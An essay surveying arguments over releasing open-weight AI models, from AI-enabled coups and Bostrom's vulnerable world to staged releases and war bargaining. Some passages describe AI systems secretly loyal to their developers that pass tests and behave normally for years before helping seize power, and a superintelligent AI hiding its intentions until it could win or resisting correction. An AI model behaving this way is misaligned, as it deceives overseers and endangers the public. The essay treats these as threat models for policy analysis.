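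In a later essay he recommends that governments "mandate more diffusion", according to CryptoNewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*. One way is to protect people who build products that work with an existing service without its owner's permission, such as a different app for reading a social network. This would partly address the problem with OpenAI's promise, because it doesn't depend on a powerful company remaining generous.

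### How AI could make a coup easier

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the gravest form of the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. People who seize power illegally have always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the ministries and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials detained Mikhail Gorbachev and announced that they were in charge, but the coup collapsed within days, partly because troops did not storm the Russian parliament. If AI could replace soldiers and officials, plotters would need the consent of far fewer people.

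A head of state or a military commander could concentrate power by replacing staff with AI systems that obey him personally. He could justify each replacement as a way to save money or keep up with a foreign rival. By the time others objected, there might be few people left who could disobey an illegal order.

The leaders of an AI company could instead build systems that are secretly loyal to them. These systems would pass their tests and behave normally for years, perhaps in the army as well as in offices, and then help the leaders take power. If the systems also helped develop later models, they could give those models the same loyalty.

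A small group could also gain abilities that nobody else has. Davidson and colleagues think this becomes more likely once AI can do most AI research, because the leading developer might then pull far ahead of its rivals. Its executives, or officials with authority over it, could use a very large number of expert AI systems to plan strategy, break into computers, persuade people and design weapons. Howard's distinction between the full model and the restricted service applies here too, with much higher stakes.

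Nobody has carried out a coup in this way, so all of this reasoning concerns future systems. Such a coup would require AI that can reliably do most of the work of an army or a government, and people would have to give that AI control of weapons without adequate safeguards. Neither is certain, but the safeguards would have to be in place before the systems were, so it makes sense to work on them early.

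Davidson and colleagues propose several safeguards against AI-assisted coups. Developers should train their models to refuse to help with a coup, no matter who asks, including the head of the company. Auditors should check models for secret loyalties, and companies should have enough internal security to stop an insider from adding one. Governments should set rules for their own use of AI, supervise the leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a secret loyalty in one company's models could not spread through an entire army. Developers should also share their strongest systems with several independent parties.

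That last proposal is the closest to open release, but it doesn't require anyone to publish weights. A legislature, a court or a rival company could get access under an agreement. Publishing the weights would let many more people search for secret loyalties, although they might miss a well-hidden one. It would also leave fewer abilities in the hands of a single group, but it would do little about a government that trained its own military systems in secret.

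Releasing the weights would also weaken another safeguard, since a plotter could then remove the model's refusal to help with a coup. Someone who mainly fears a coup might therefore want many independent groups to have access to the most capable models, but not want just anyone to be able to alter them.

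## The view that dangerous capabilities should not be freely released

Some critics of open technology worry less about a few people seizing power in a coup than about almost anyone being able to cause a catastrophe. They don't have to think badly of most people, because if millions of people can do something terrible, only one of them has to choose to do it. These critics would therefore keep a few capabilities away from the public, even if that means only a government or a company has them.

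### Joy's warning about knowledge

The American programmer Bill Joy was an unlikely critic of open knowledge because he had spent years distributing his own software. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) differed from the weapons of the twentieth century. An atomic bomb required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons usually required large facilities. Joy expected the new technologies to let an individual or a small group cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. The results might also copy themselves, so an engineered germ, unlike a bomb, could keep spreading after its release.

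Joy doubted that defences would help, because he thought they would be as dangerous as the threats. An artificial immune system for the whole planet, for example, might attack the living things it was supposed to protect. He therefore proposed "relinquishment", which meant agreeing not to develop the most dangerous technologies or even pursue some kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons. These weapons would have taken enormous effort to create, but others could then have copied them easily. The same is true of a leading AI model's weights.

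Joy's example is less encouraging than he thought, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons and secretly ran a huge programme anyway. Joy knew that civilian technologies would be even harder to check, because companies would develop them for profit, and he accepted that inspections would mean giving up some privacy and freedom. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that these developments were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead.

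Joy was also wrong about the timing, at least for nanotechnology. He thought machines that could assemble almost anything from atoms were likely within 20 years, and nobody has built one. But his argument depends only on one sufficiently dangerous technology arriving eventually.

### Bostrom's easy nukes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning they brought both benefit and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Once drawn, a ball can't be put back. Bostrom thinks people have avoided a black ball so far because they were lucky, not because they were careful.

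Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery.

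Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the government had closed the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have discovered it independently. Police could have seized batteries and window panes, but people couldn't have given up metal, and broken glass would have lain around for years. In the end, extortionists, fanatics and people who were merely curious would have destroyed many cities.

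Bostrom's story shows how bad an easily made weapon could be, but not that withholding one would work. Secrecy about a simple idea fails because other people can rediscover it, and Bostrom himself considers censorship a stopgap at best. A model's weights are easier to withhold because nobody can work out billions of numbers by reasoning alone. A rival has to train its own model, which takes money, chips and time.

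### The semi-anarchic default condition

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

1. Governments cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from committing a serious crime.
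2. No global authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
3. People's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

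He describes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Type and example | What goes wrong | Who does the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1, "easy nukes" | Mass destruction becomes easy | A few individuals or small groups with extreme motives |
| Type-2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful actors gain by using destructive weapons, for instance by attacking first | States, out of fear or for gain |
| Type-2b, "worse global warming" | Many slightly harmful actions add up to a disaster | Very large numbers of ordinary people and firms |
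| Type-0, "surprising strangelets" | A technology has a hidden danger, such as a physics experiment that destroys the planet | People who used it in good faith |

Open release matters most for easy nukes, because it gives more people the weapon. Withholding a technology from the public would not help when two governments each expect the other to attack first.

The amount of harm matters as well as the ease of causing it. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, but that civilisation would probably last only a few years if the same team could make a germ that killed billions. A model that helps people commit fraud is therefore much less worrying than one that gives the same amount of help in starting a pandemic.

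### How the number of people changes the risk

Suppose n people can each cause a disaster, and each does so in a given year with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that one particular person does not is 1 − p. The chance that none of them does is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 100,000, the results are as follows:

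| People who can cause a disaster | Average disasters a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

The risk also builds up over time. With 10,000 people, the chance of at least one disaster in ten years is 63%.

The value of p here is only an illustration, and nobody knows the true value. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. Even so, a small restriction does little when very many people have access. With the value used here, reducing the number of people with access from a million to 500,000 still leaves a 99.3% chance of a disaster each year. A restriction has to exclude nearly everyone to lower the risk much, so people who take this view usually want the weights to stay in a few places.

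The same reasoning applies to developers who mean well. Bostrom points out that if enough people can each act alone, one of them will probably act unwisely. Suppose 20 developers each have a model they ought to withhold, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 64%. The least cautious developer may in effect decide for everyone, although the others can still delay the release by withholding their own models.

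### Access, independence and defence

The calculation assumes that everyone who wants to cause a disaster and has access to the means can succeed, but in practice most attackers fail. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander notes that the median death toll of the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents is zero. If p counts attempts and only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the yearly risk from a million people falls from near certainty to about 10%. But a capable AI model might raise the success rate by correcting attackers' mistakes, which would make past failures less reassuring. Researchers have to measure how much current models help attackers.

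People's chances of success are also correlated, for example because they may all rely on the same recipe. If there is an even chance that the recipe works for nobody, the risk of a disaster can't exceed 50%, however many people have it. One attack may also inspire others. For the same average number of disasters, this means more years with none and some years with several.

If Howard is right that criminals would steal or buy restricted models, withholding a model mostly excludes people who would have done no harm. The risk therefore falls much less, proportionally, than the number of users.

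The calculation also assumes that defences never improve. If better defences halve p every year, the chance that a disaster ever happens with 10,000 people is 18%, whereas with a constant p it would pass 99% within 50 years. With a million people, a disaster is almost certain in the first year, before defences can improve enough to prevent it. This is a good argument for delaying a dangerous release, but a weaker one for withholding it forever.

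Bostrom agrees that protective technology can end a vulnerability. He recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, an approach he calls "differential technological development". He thinks delaying a dangerous technology by even one month could be worthwhile if every month without a defence carries a significant risk. But he suspects that some weapons, perhaps including nuclear ones, may never have an adequate defence.

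Alexander counts governments among the defences, because they react strongly once something bad has happened. He reasons that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, so he expects a small attack to frighten governments into banning open weights before a huge one becomes possible. He admits that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no small attack first. A ban would also not remove weights people had already downloaded, so it would prevent the worst attacks only if those models were not capable of them.

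### Should AI be open?

Alexander had made a much stronger case against openness eleven years earlier, when OpenAI's founders promised to share their work with everyone. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) tells a story similar to easy nukes. Worried elites want to stop any country from monopolising atomic weapons, so they design a bomb that people can make from car parts and send the instructions to every household. A bomb built slightly wrong destroys a hemisphere, and both hemispheres are gone within a week.

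The story is about carelessness more than malice. Sam Altman, one of the founders, had argued that many AIs in the hands of mostly good people would stop the occasional bad actor. Alexander replied that this assumes people can control the AIs at all. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral would win a fair race because testing takes time. Dr. Good might still win if the best researchers all joined him, but if he publishes his work, Dr. Amoral can use it without doing the tests.

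His argument relies on two claims. One is that AI might go very quickly from fairly stupid to far beyond human ability, which people in the field call a "hard takeoff". The other is that a very capable AI would be hard to control and might resist correction. He agreed that OpenAI's plan made the most sense if progress turned out to be slow and control easy.

He also thought a monopoly was much less dangerous than extinction, because a government would break up a company that became too powerful, and the United States had mostly not exploited its brief monopoly on nuclear weapons. This reasonably answers people who fear a rich company, but it is a poor answer to those who fear that a head of state will use AI to replace everyone who might disobey him, since the government would then be the threat.

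Some people inside OpenAI shared his concern. Ilya Sutskever, another of its founders, wrote that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. He said OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI (reproduced in Willison, 2024). He still thought sharing everything was right in the short term, because it helped with recruitment.

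*A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016) answered Alexander's essay by pointing to the scale of computing that the first human-level AI would require. Hibbard wanted the public to oppose secret, large-scale AI projects.

Alexander now accepts that this changes his argument. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that he and other early critics "didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet". They had pictured AI as a clever algorithm that could leak and let anyone who got it compete with the best laboratories. Today, he says, people who download a model can use it but can't improve on it. That is a slight overstatement, because they can retrain it for particular purposes, including harmful ones. But few of them could afford to train a more capable successor, and Dr. Amoral would need an enormous amount of hardware as well as Dr. Good's files to build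 one.

The change weakens the argument about a careless race much more than the argument about misuse, because someone who wants to break into computers doesn't need to build the next model if the current one is good enough.

### From openness to nonproliferation

By 2023 researchers were looking for alternatives to publishing everything or nothing. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler et al., 2023) evaluates the risks and benefits of publishing highly capable models, along with other ways to pursue the aims of open source. For example, a developer might give outsiders enough access to check a model for flaws without publishing the weights. That would not help someone who wants a copy that no company can switch off. Seger worries about concentrated power as well as the dangers of open release.

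*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats the problem as one of national security. It proposes that states keep AI capabilities that could serve as weapons away from "rogue actors", which it calls nonproliferation, by analogy with nuclear policy. The other two parts of the strategy are deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI, and competitiveness, in which states use AI to strengthen their economies and armies.

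Nonproliferation in this sense addresses capabilities that would let almost anyone cause mass destruction, as if nuclear weapons were easy to make, while deterrence addresses the threat from powerful states. A developer who published a model with dangerous capabilities would defeat nonproliferation, since nobody can choose who downloads it. But the strategy leaves those capabilities with states and encourages them to acquire more, so it requires people to trust their governments much more than supporters of open models would like. The nuclear analogy also has limits, because copying a model takes no rare material like uranium.

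Few people now call for a full ban on open weights. In August 2026 Alexander found nobody who admitted to leading a campaign for one. Some members of the Trump administration disliked Chinese open models but had not asked for a full ban, and most AI safety organisations had stayed neutral. He knew of none that made a ban central to its work, though he said he might have missed one. Alexander is also neutral. He doubts that open weights can last, but he values the freedom they give people and would rather see what happens than use up political goodwill on a ban.

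Most critics instead object to releasing particular capabilities. Anthropic, for example, supports open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities. This condition could still exclude the best models. Alexander reports that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. By then, a rule against releasing those abilities might affect the leading developers much as a ban would.

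### The power that prevention requires

Bostrom's own remedies would create the kind of power that supporters of open models fear. He thinks governments may need to watch everyone all the time to stop any individual from using an easily made weapon. He imagines each person wearing a necklace with cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately sinister name "freedom tag". AI examines the recordings, and officers intervene if someone seems to be preparing an attack. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's output.

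He also wants a global authority that can force states to cooperate when civilisation depends on it. On his argument, this authority need not be democratic, and a dominant superpower would be enough.

Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect a dictator from rebellion and that a world government would be a "single point of failure", the same phrase that Microsoft's letter used about closed models. If people with a harmful ideology captured it, they might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Even if governments built a system only for emergencies, it would be available to the first government that wanted to abuse it. He suggests requiring permission from several independent bodies before the system can operate, but he doesn't claim to know whether this would work. He also doesn't say whether the benefits of such measures outweigh the harms. The economist Robin Hanson (2018),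 in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is more sceptical. He doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

The earlier calculation also applies to the people in charge. Suppose five governments or companies control a dangerous technology, and each has a 1% chance every year of using it to seize power. The chance that at least one does is about 5% in a year and 40% over a decade. These numbers are invented too, but a ruler has much more to gain from abusing power than most people have from destroying a city. Giving fewer people access doesn't make the risk small if those who still have it are more tempted to abuse it.

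Milder measures would avoid some of these problems. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine to make it at home, and checking the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories. A hosted AI model is similar to the DNA service because the company can refuse suspicious requests without watching what everyone does at home. These measures give the providers some power, but far less than a world government would have.

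People who fear surveillance also have a reason to want the most dangerous capabilities withheld, because a catastrophe could lead the public to accept harsh security measures. Bostrom thinks that if easily made nuclear weapons had already destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

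## The view that each release should be tested and staged

Many people in this debate would rather judge models one at a time than defend openness or secrecy in general. They would release the models that add little danger, hold back the ones that add a lot, and use any delay to prepare for when everyone has them. This approach requires far less power than the surveillance Bostrom describes, but it depends on a reliable way to measure danger and enough time to act on the result.

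### Measuring the added risk

People who want to judge a release usually start from its marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a procedure with six steps. One of their examples is automated vulnerability detection, which means using software to find security flaws in other software:

1. **Identify the threat.** Someone uses an open model to find a flaw in a program and break in. It matters whether this is a lone hacker, a small group or a state, because their resources differ so much.
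2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers already have automatic tools for finding flaws, some of them free. They need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to worry about all of them.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Companies run the same tools on their own software, pay outsiders who report flaws, and protect their systems in layers so that one flaw isn't enough.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had successfully automated the search with an open model. They also doubted that a closed model's developer could reliably spot misuse, because attackers and defenders make similar requests.
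5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk.** Models can improve the existing tools, explain what a piece of malware does and watch for signs of a break-in. Defenders may gain more from this because they have better access to their own systems.
6. **State the assumptions.** Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not greatly change the offense-defense balance.

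They concluded that the marginal risk was low in that case but considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image models let unskilled people make such images of a particular person, many of the models run on a laptop, and victims had already suffered harm. A single verdict on all open models would have been wrong about one of these two risks.

The conclusion about vulnerability detection should be revisited. In August 2026, researchers at Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. That week the Chinese developer Z.ai reported that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws. Neither report settles how much open weights add to the risk, but step four would now have some evidence to consider.

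Kapoor and colleagues admit that their procedure is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It provides no way to weigh the risk of a release against its benefits, or to count what people lose if a developer withholds the model. It also misses dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

### What tests can show

To judge how dangerous a new model is, developers need something to compare it with, and their choice of comparison can decide the result. OpenAI published gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. As Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel explain in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the company first delayed the release, trained gpt-oss to carry out malicious tasks, and measured how dangerous it became. It decided that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than models people could already use.

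*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's best closed models on a test of practical biological knowledge. Other open-weight models, including DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, did about as well. OpenAI's conclusion was therefore reasonable on its own terms, but it depended partly on what less cautious developers had already published.

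Zhang also thinks developers are too vague about which attackers worry them. He wants them to describe the attacker's skill, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time before they run a test. Giving students a week with a model is weak evidence of what a well-funded group could do in a year.

Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive testing it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

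A lot therefore depends on whether developers must prove that a model is safe or critics must prove that it is dangerous. Hardly any capable model will pass if developers have to prove safety, but critics may not be able to prove danger until someone has used the model to cause harm. People can agree on every step of the procedure and still disagree about who should have to prove their case.

### Anthropic's answer to the industry letter

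Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. In July 2026 Anthropic replied that it had never advocated one and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". It argued that stopping American companies from using Chinese models would not stop criminals from using them, because the criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American companies.

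In the statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes two fears. The greater one is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain lasting military superiority or repress its own people. This danger does not depend on whether that government publishes the weights, and a model trained in secret for an army could be the most dangerous of all. His second fear is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will not behave as intended. Open weights matter to the second fear because developers cannot monitor or withdraw them.

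Anthropic supports three measures:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling.
- Governments should deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should have to pass through safety testing before release.

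The first two mainly address the fear of an authoritarian rival. They would also hold back some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors, so readers may want better evidence for them than Anthropic's word. The third treats open and closed models alike, but Anthropic does not say how badly a model would have to do before someone stopped its release. Amodei also says testing would have to be global to work, which means China would have to agree. He thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, because they threaten China too.

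Anthropic agrees with the industry letter that open weights widen access, strengthen some kinds of competition and give customers more control. It rejects two claims it attributes to the letter: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years to reach everyone.

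In the letter that Microsoft published, the signatories wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They did not claim that defenders always come out ahead. Their disagreement with Anthropic is about timing. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Anthropic wants to look for the danger before anyone has been harmed.

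Anthropic also says that testing, not assumption, should settle whether open models carry more risk. Its own head of international business, Guillaume Princen, seems less willing to wait for the results. By November he was saying that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*

### Adaptation buffers

If a model fails its test and the developer withholds it, other developers will probably reach the same capability before long, so the delay is useful only if people use the time to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) proposed reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread, as well as limiting its spread. The policy researcher Helen Toner developed a similar idea in 2025.

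Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts most of the case for keeping dangerous models from the public. She thinks AI may make devastating attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that the world isn't ready. But she doesn't think anyone can restrict a given capability for long.

Toner's reason is that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while matching what last year's best model could do gets rapidly cheaper. A government can hope to keep track of the few organisations that can afford to train the best model, but a terrorist needs only one that is good enough. Toner says it often takes only a couple of years for something that required a world-class computing cluster to run on a laptop with a good gaming chip.

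She compares this to a world where building a nuclear bomb takes less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch the mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

Toner therefore treats the gap between the best models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For cyberattacks, they could train the operators of power grids and water systems, build the new capabilities into defensive software, and plan how to recover from a major attack. For biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile masks and protective clothing, and develop vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. She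 says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these measures only as a sketch.

She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the open release of a new capability, which she supports for limited periods. Researchers can also predict dangerous capabilities earlier, so preparation starts sooner. In her view, it was already time in 2025 to prepare for models that help novices make known pathogens.

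The second way may now matter more. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed ones. In that time, a hospital can install an urgent software update but probably can't replace its old equipment, and nobody can build a vaccine factory. Slower preparations like these have to begin well before the first closed model has the capability. How much a short delay reduces the harm also depends on how quickly defenders use it.

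Toner admits that her strategy could fail if AI advances so fast that several threats arrive together, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to human misuse. People have adapted to dangerous tools many times, but they have no experience of machines more capable than themselves, and she is much less confident that they could adapt to those.

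### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on the marginal-risk procedure, are more critical of restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that governments should reject nonproliferation and focus their policy on resilience, meaning a society's capacity to deal with harm.

They think restrictions are brittle. If a country relies on keeping a capability out of the wrong hands, one stolen file or one cheaper way to train a model can undo its defence, and nobody will have prepared for that. Restrictions also leave more people relying on the same few models, with the same flaws. Computer worms spread so easily in the 2000s partly because so many people used Microsoft Windows.

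Narayanan and Kapoor sort measures for resilience into four groups. Governments can protect the institutions that AI might weaken, such as a free press. They can build their own expertise and pay for research on risks. They can set up early warning systems, protect whistleblowers and encourage defenders to adopt AI. They can also promote competition, partly through open models. Narayanan and Kapoor think the first three would help however AI develops, but they concede that promoting competition might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend it anyway, with caution and a readiness to change course, because they expect AI to develop more like electricity or the internet.

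They apply the same thinking to bioterrorism, arguing that people can already find information about biological weapons online, so whatever stops a terrorist from getting the materials today should also stop one who has help from AI. This is a good argument for guarding the materials, but it is less convincing if AI greatly increases the number of competent attempts. Safeguards that stop most plots when there are only a few could still miss several out of hundreds.

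They returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They estimate that restrictions can cause a delay of a few months at most, and worry that a government determined to get a longer delay would need ever greater control over what people may publish and research. But they consider voluntary testing before release fairly mild, and think it could give defenders time to prepare. On this point they are close to Toner, who also wants short delays.

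Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the early internet. Worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds brought down some of the largest shopping sites. People responded with safer browsers, faster updates and rewards for reporting flaws rather than restrictions on access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the transition was painful and that government action might have made it less painful.

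They also acknowledge that the American government is bad at this kind of work, which requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. That is a serious problem for their view, because a government that rejects restrictions and then fails to pay for the defences meant to replace them leaves people exposed to the danger.

### Waiting for a warning

Scott Alexander argues in a 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten that the public hates to prepare for disasters but reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, once they happen. His examples are the 9/11 attacks, Covid and the break-in at Hugging Face. He therefore concludes that campaigners should push for early action only where waiting for the first sign of harm would be too late.

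He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI passes this test because the AI would hide its intentions until it could win. Criminal hacking fails it because he expects billions of dollars in damage, then a panic, then a ban on open weights, long before anyone loses the internet. He thinks bioterrorism fails too, because he expects small attacks before huge ones.

His own strongest counterargument is that AI may improve too fast for a small attack to come first. He accepts this as a risk, but he expects better tools to tempt more people to attempt attacks. Even if they don't, he thinks the hacking alone would alarm the public enough.

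The evidence for his prediction is mixed so far. Companies kept publishing powerful open-weight models after the attack on Taiwan's government, so the attack evidently didn't cause the panic he predicts, though it may have been too small to do so. A public frightened by hacking might also demand rules about hacking and put off rules about biology.

Alexander's case is partly tactical, since he thinks supporters of open weights are too strong to beat in advance. Someone could accept this advice and still want the hospitals to start preparing now, because improving their defenses doesn't require the same political fight as passing a law against open weights.

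### Staged releases in practice

OpenAI tried an early staged release with GPT-2 in 2019. It published the smallest of four versions in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, after saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two researchers from Brown University had trained and published their own copy of the full-sized model. The delay gave people some time to study machine-written text, but GPT-2 did not cause the widespread deception that had been feared, so the episode provides little evidence about how staging works when a model is dangerous.

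Developers now hold back more capable models. Many have published safety policies built from if-then commitments, which require the developer to add certain protections if a model crosses a certain capability threshold. Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the public because of the model's hacking abilities, as Zhang describes, and gave selected organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme. OpenAI has limited the full cyber capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers, and runs a grant programme for cybersecurity. These programmes create a defender-first window, a period when selected defenders have a capability before everyone else does.

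Z.ai took a similar approach with GLM-5.3, a model whose weights it intended to release openly. When it announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments in the meantime. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known security flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios.

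*GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026), from the Italian site IlSoftware.it, reports that Z.ai kept to its timetable, and anyone can now download the weights from the *GLM-5.3* page on Hugging Face. The licence requires some large companies to pass a Z.ai security review before they host the model for others. This requirement won't stop a criminal from misusing a private copy, and Z.ai admitted that it couldn't control what people did with the model after release.

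Two weeks is enough to run tests and fix an urgent flaw or two, but it is very little time for the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software. Z.ai's models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, and somebody has to check each one, write a repair and persuade users to install it. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws, so it could have published a version without that training and kept the stronger one for its partners until they had repaired more of the flaws.

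### Who gets early access and who ignores the delay

A developer that gives a few partners early access will tend to choose organisations it knows and trusts. Large technology companies and banks can use such a model at once because they already have security teams. Narayanan and Kapoor call Project Glasswing and OpenAI's grants important but insufficient, and worry about the schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies that have few defences now. People who fear concentrated power object that the partners get a private advantage over their competitors as well as over criminals.

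Even a well-known company can be left out. Hugging Face was left out after its break-in and had to rely instead on GLM-5.2, an earlier open model from Z.ai. Admitting more defenders would help, but each new partner makes a leak more likely. An alternative is to give smaller organisations the model's results without the model itself. Z.ai offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, who then don't need the hardware or expertise to run GLM-5.3 themselves.

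The other main objection is that one developer's restraint doesn't stop others from releasing similar models. Özcan and colleagues point out that within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. A careful developer may lose customers and protect the public for only a few weeks. Özcan and colleagues therefore want common standards, with stricter conditions for more capable models. For some high-stakes uses, developers might release the weights only to verified users.

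A rival that sees no benefit in such standards can still ignore them, so some people would offer a reward for following them. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving American laboratories the protection from competition law that they want in order to cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after it passed an independent risk evaluation. This would give American companies a reason to test and share their models, but it offers nothing to Chinese developers, which don't need an exemption from American competition law to publish whatever they like.

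## Whether sharing capability makes war less likely

Political scientists have studied whether sharing technology prevents wars, using statistics on past conflicts and formal models that specify what each side wants and knows. Their results depend heavily on the technology shared and how quickly recipients can use it.

### Why governments fight when they could settle

Even the winner of a war loses lives and money, so two governments could both benefit from agreeing to roughly the result they expect from a war instead of fighting it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why they sometimes fight anyway.

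Suppose countries A and B both claim a territory worth 1. If they fight, A has a 0.6 chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 0.1 from the fighting whatever the outcome. A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a war, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than fighting. Fearon calls these splits the bargaining range. If p is A's chance of winning, and fighting would lose A an amount a and B an amount b, the range runs from p − a to p + b.

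The calculation assumes that the two sides can divide what they are disputing and that their leaders don't like risk for its own sake. Fearon thinks governments can divide most things, because they can add money or concessions on other issues to a deal. As late as 1898, the American president looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

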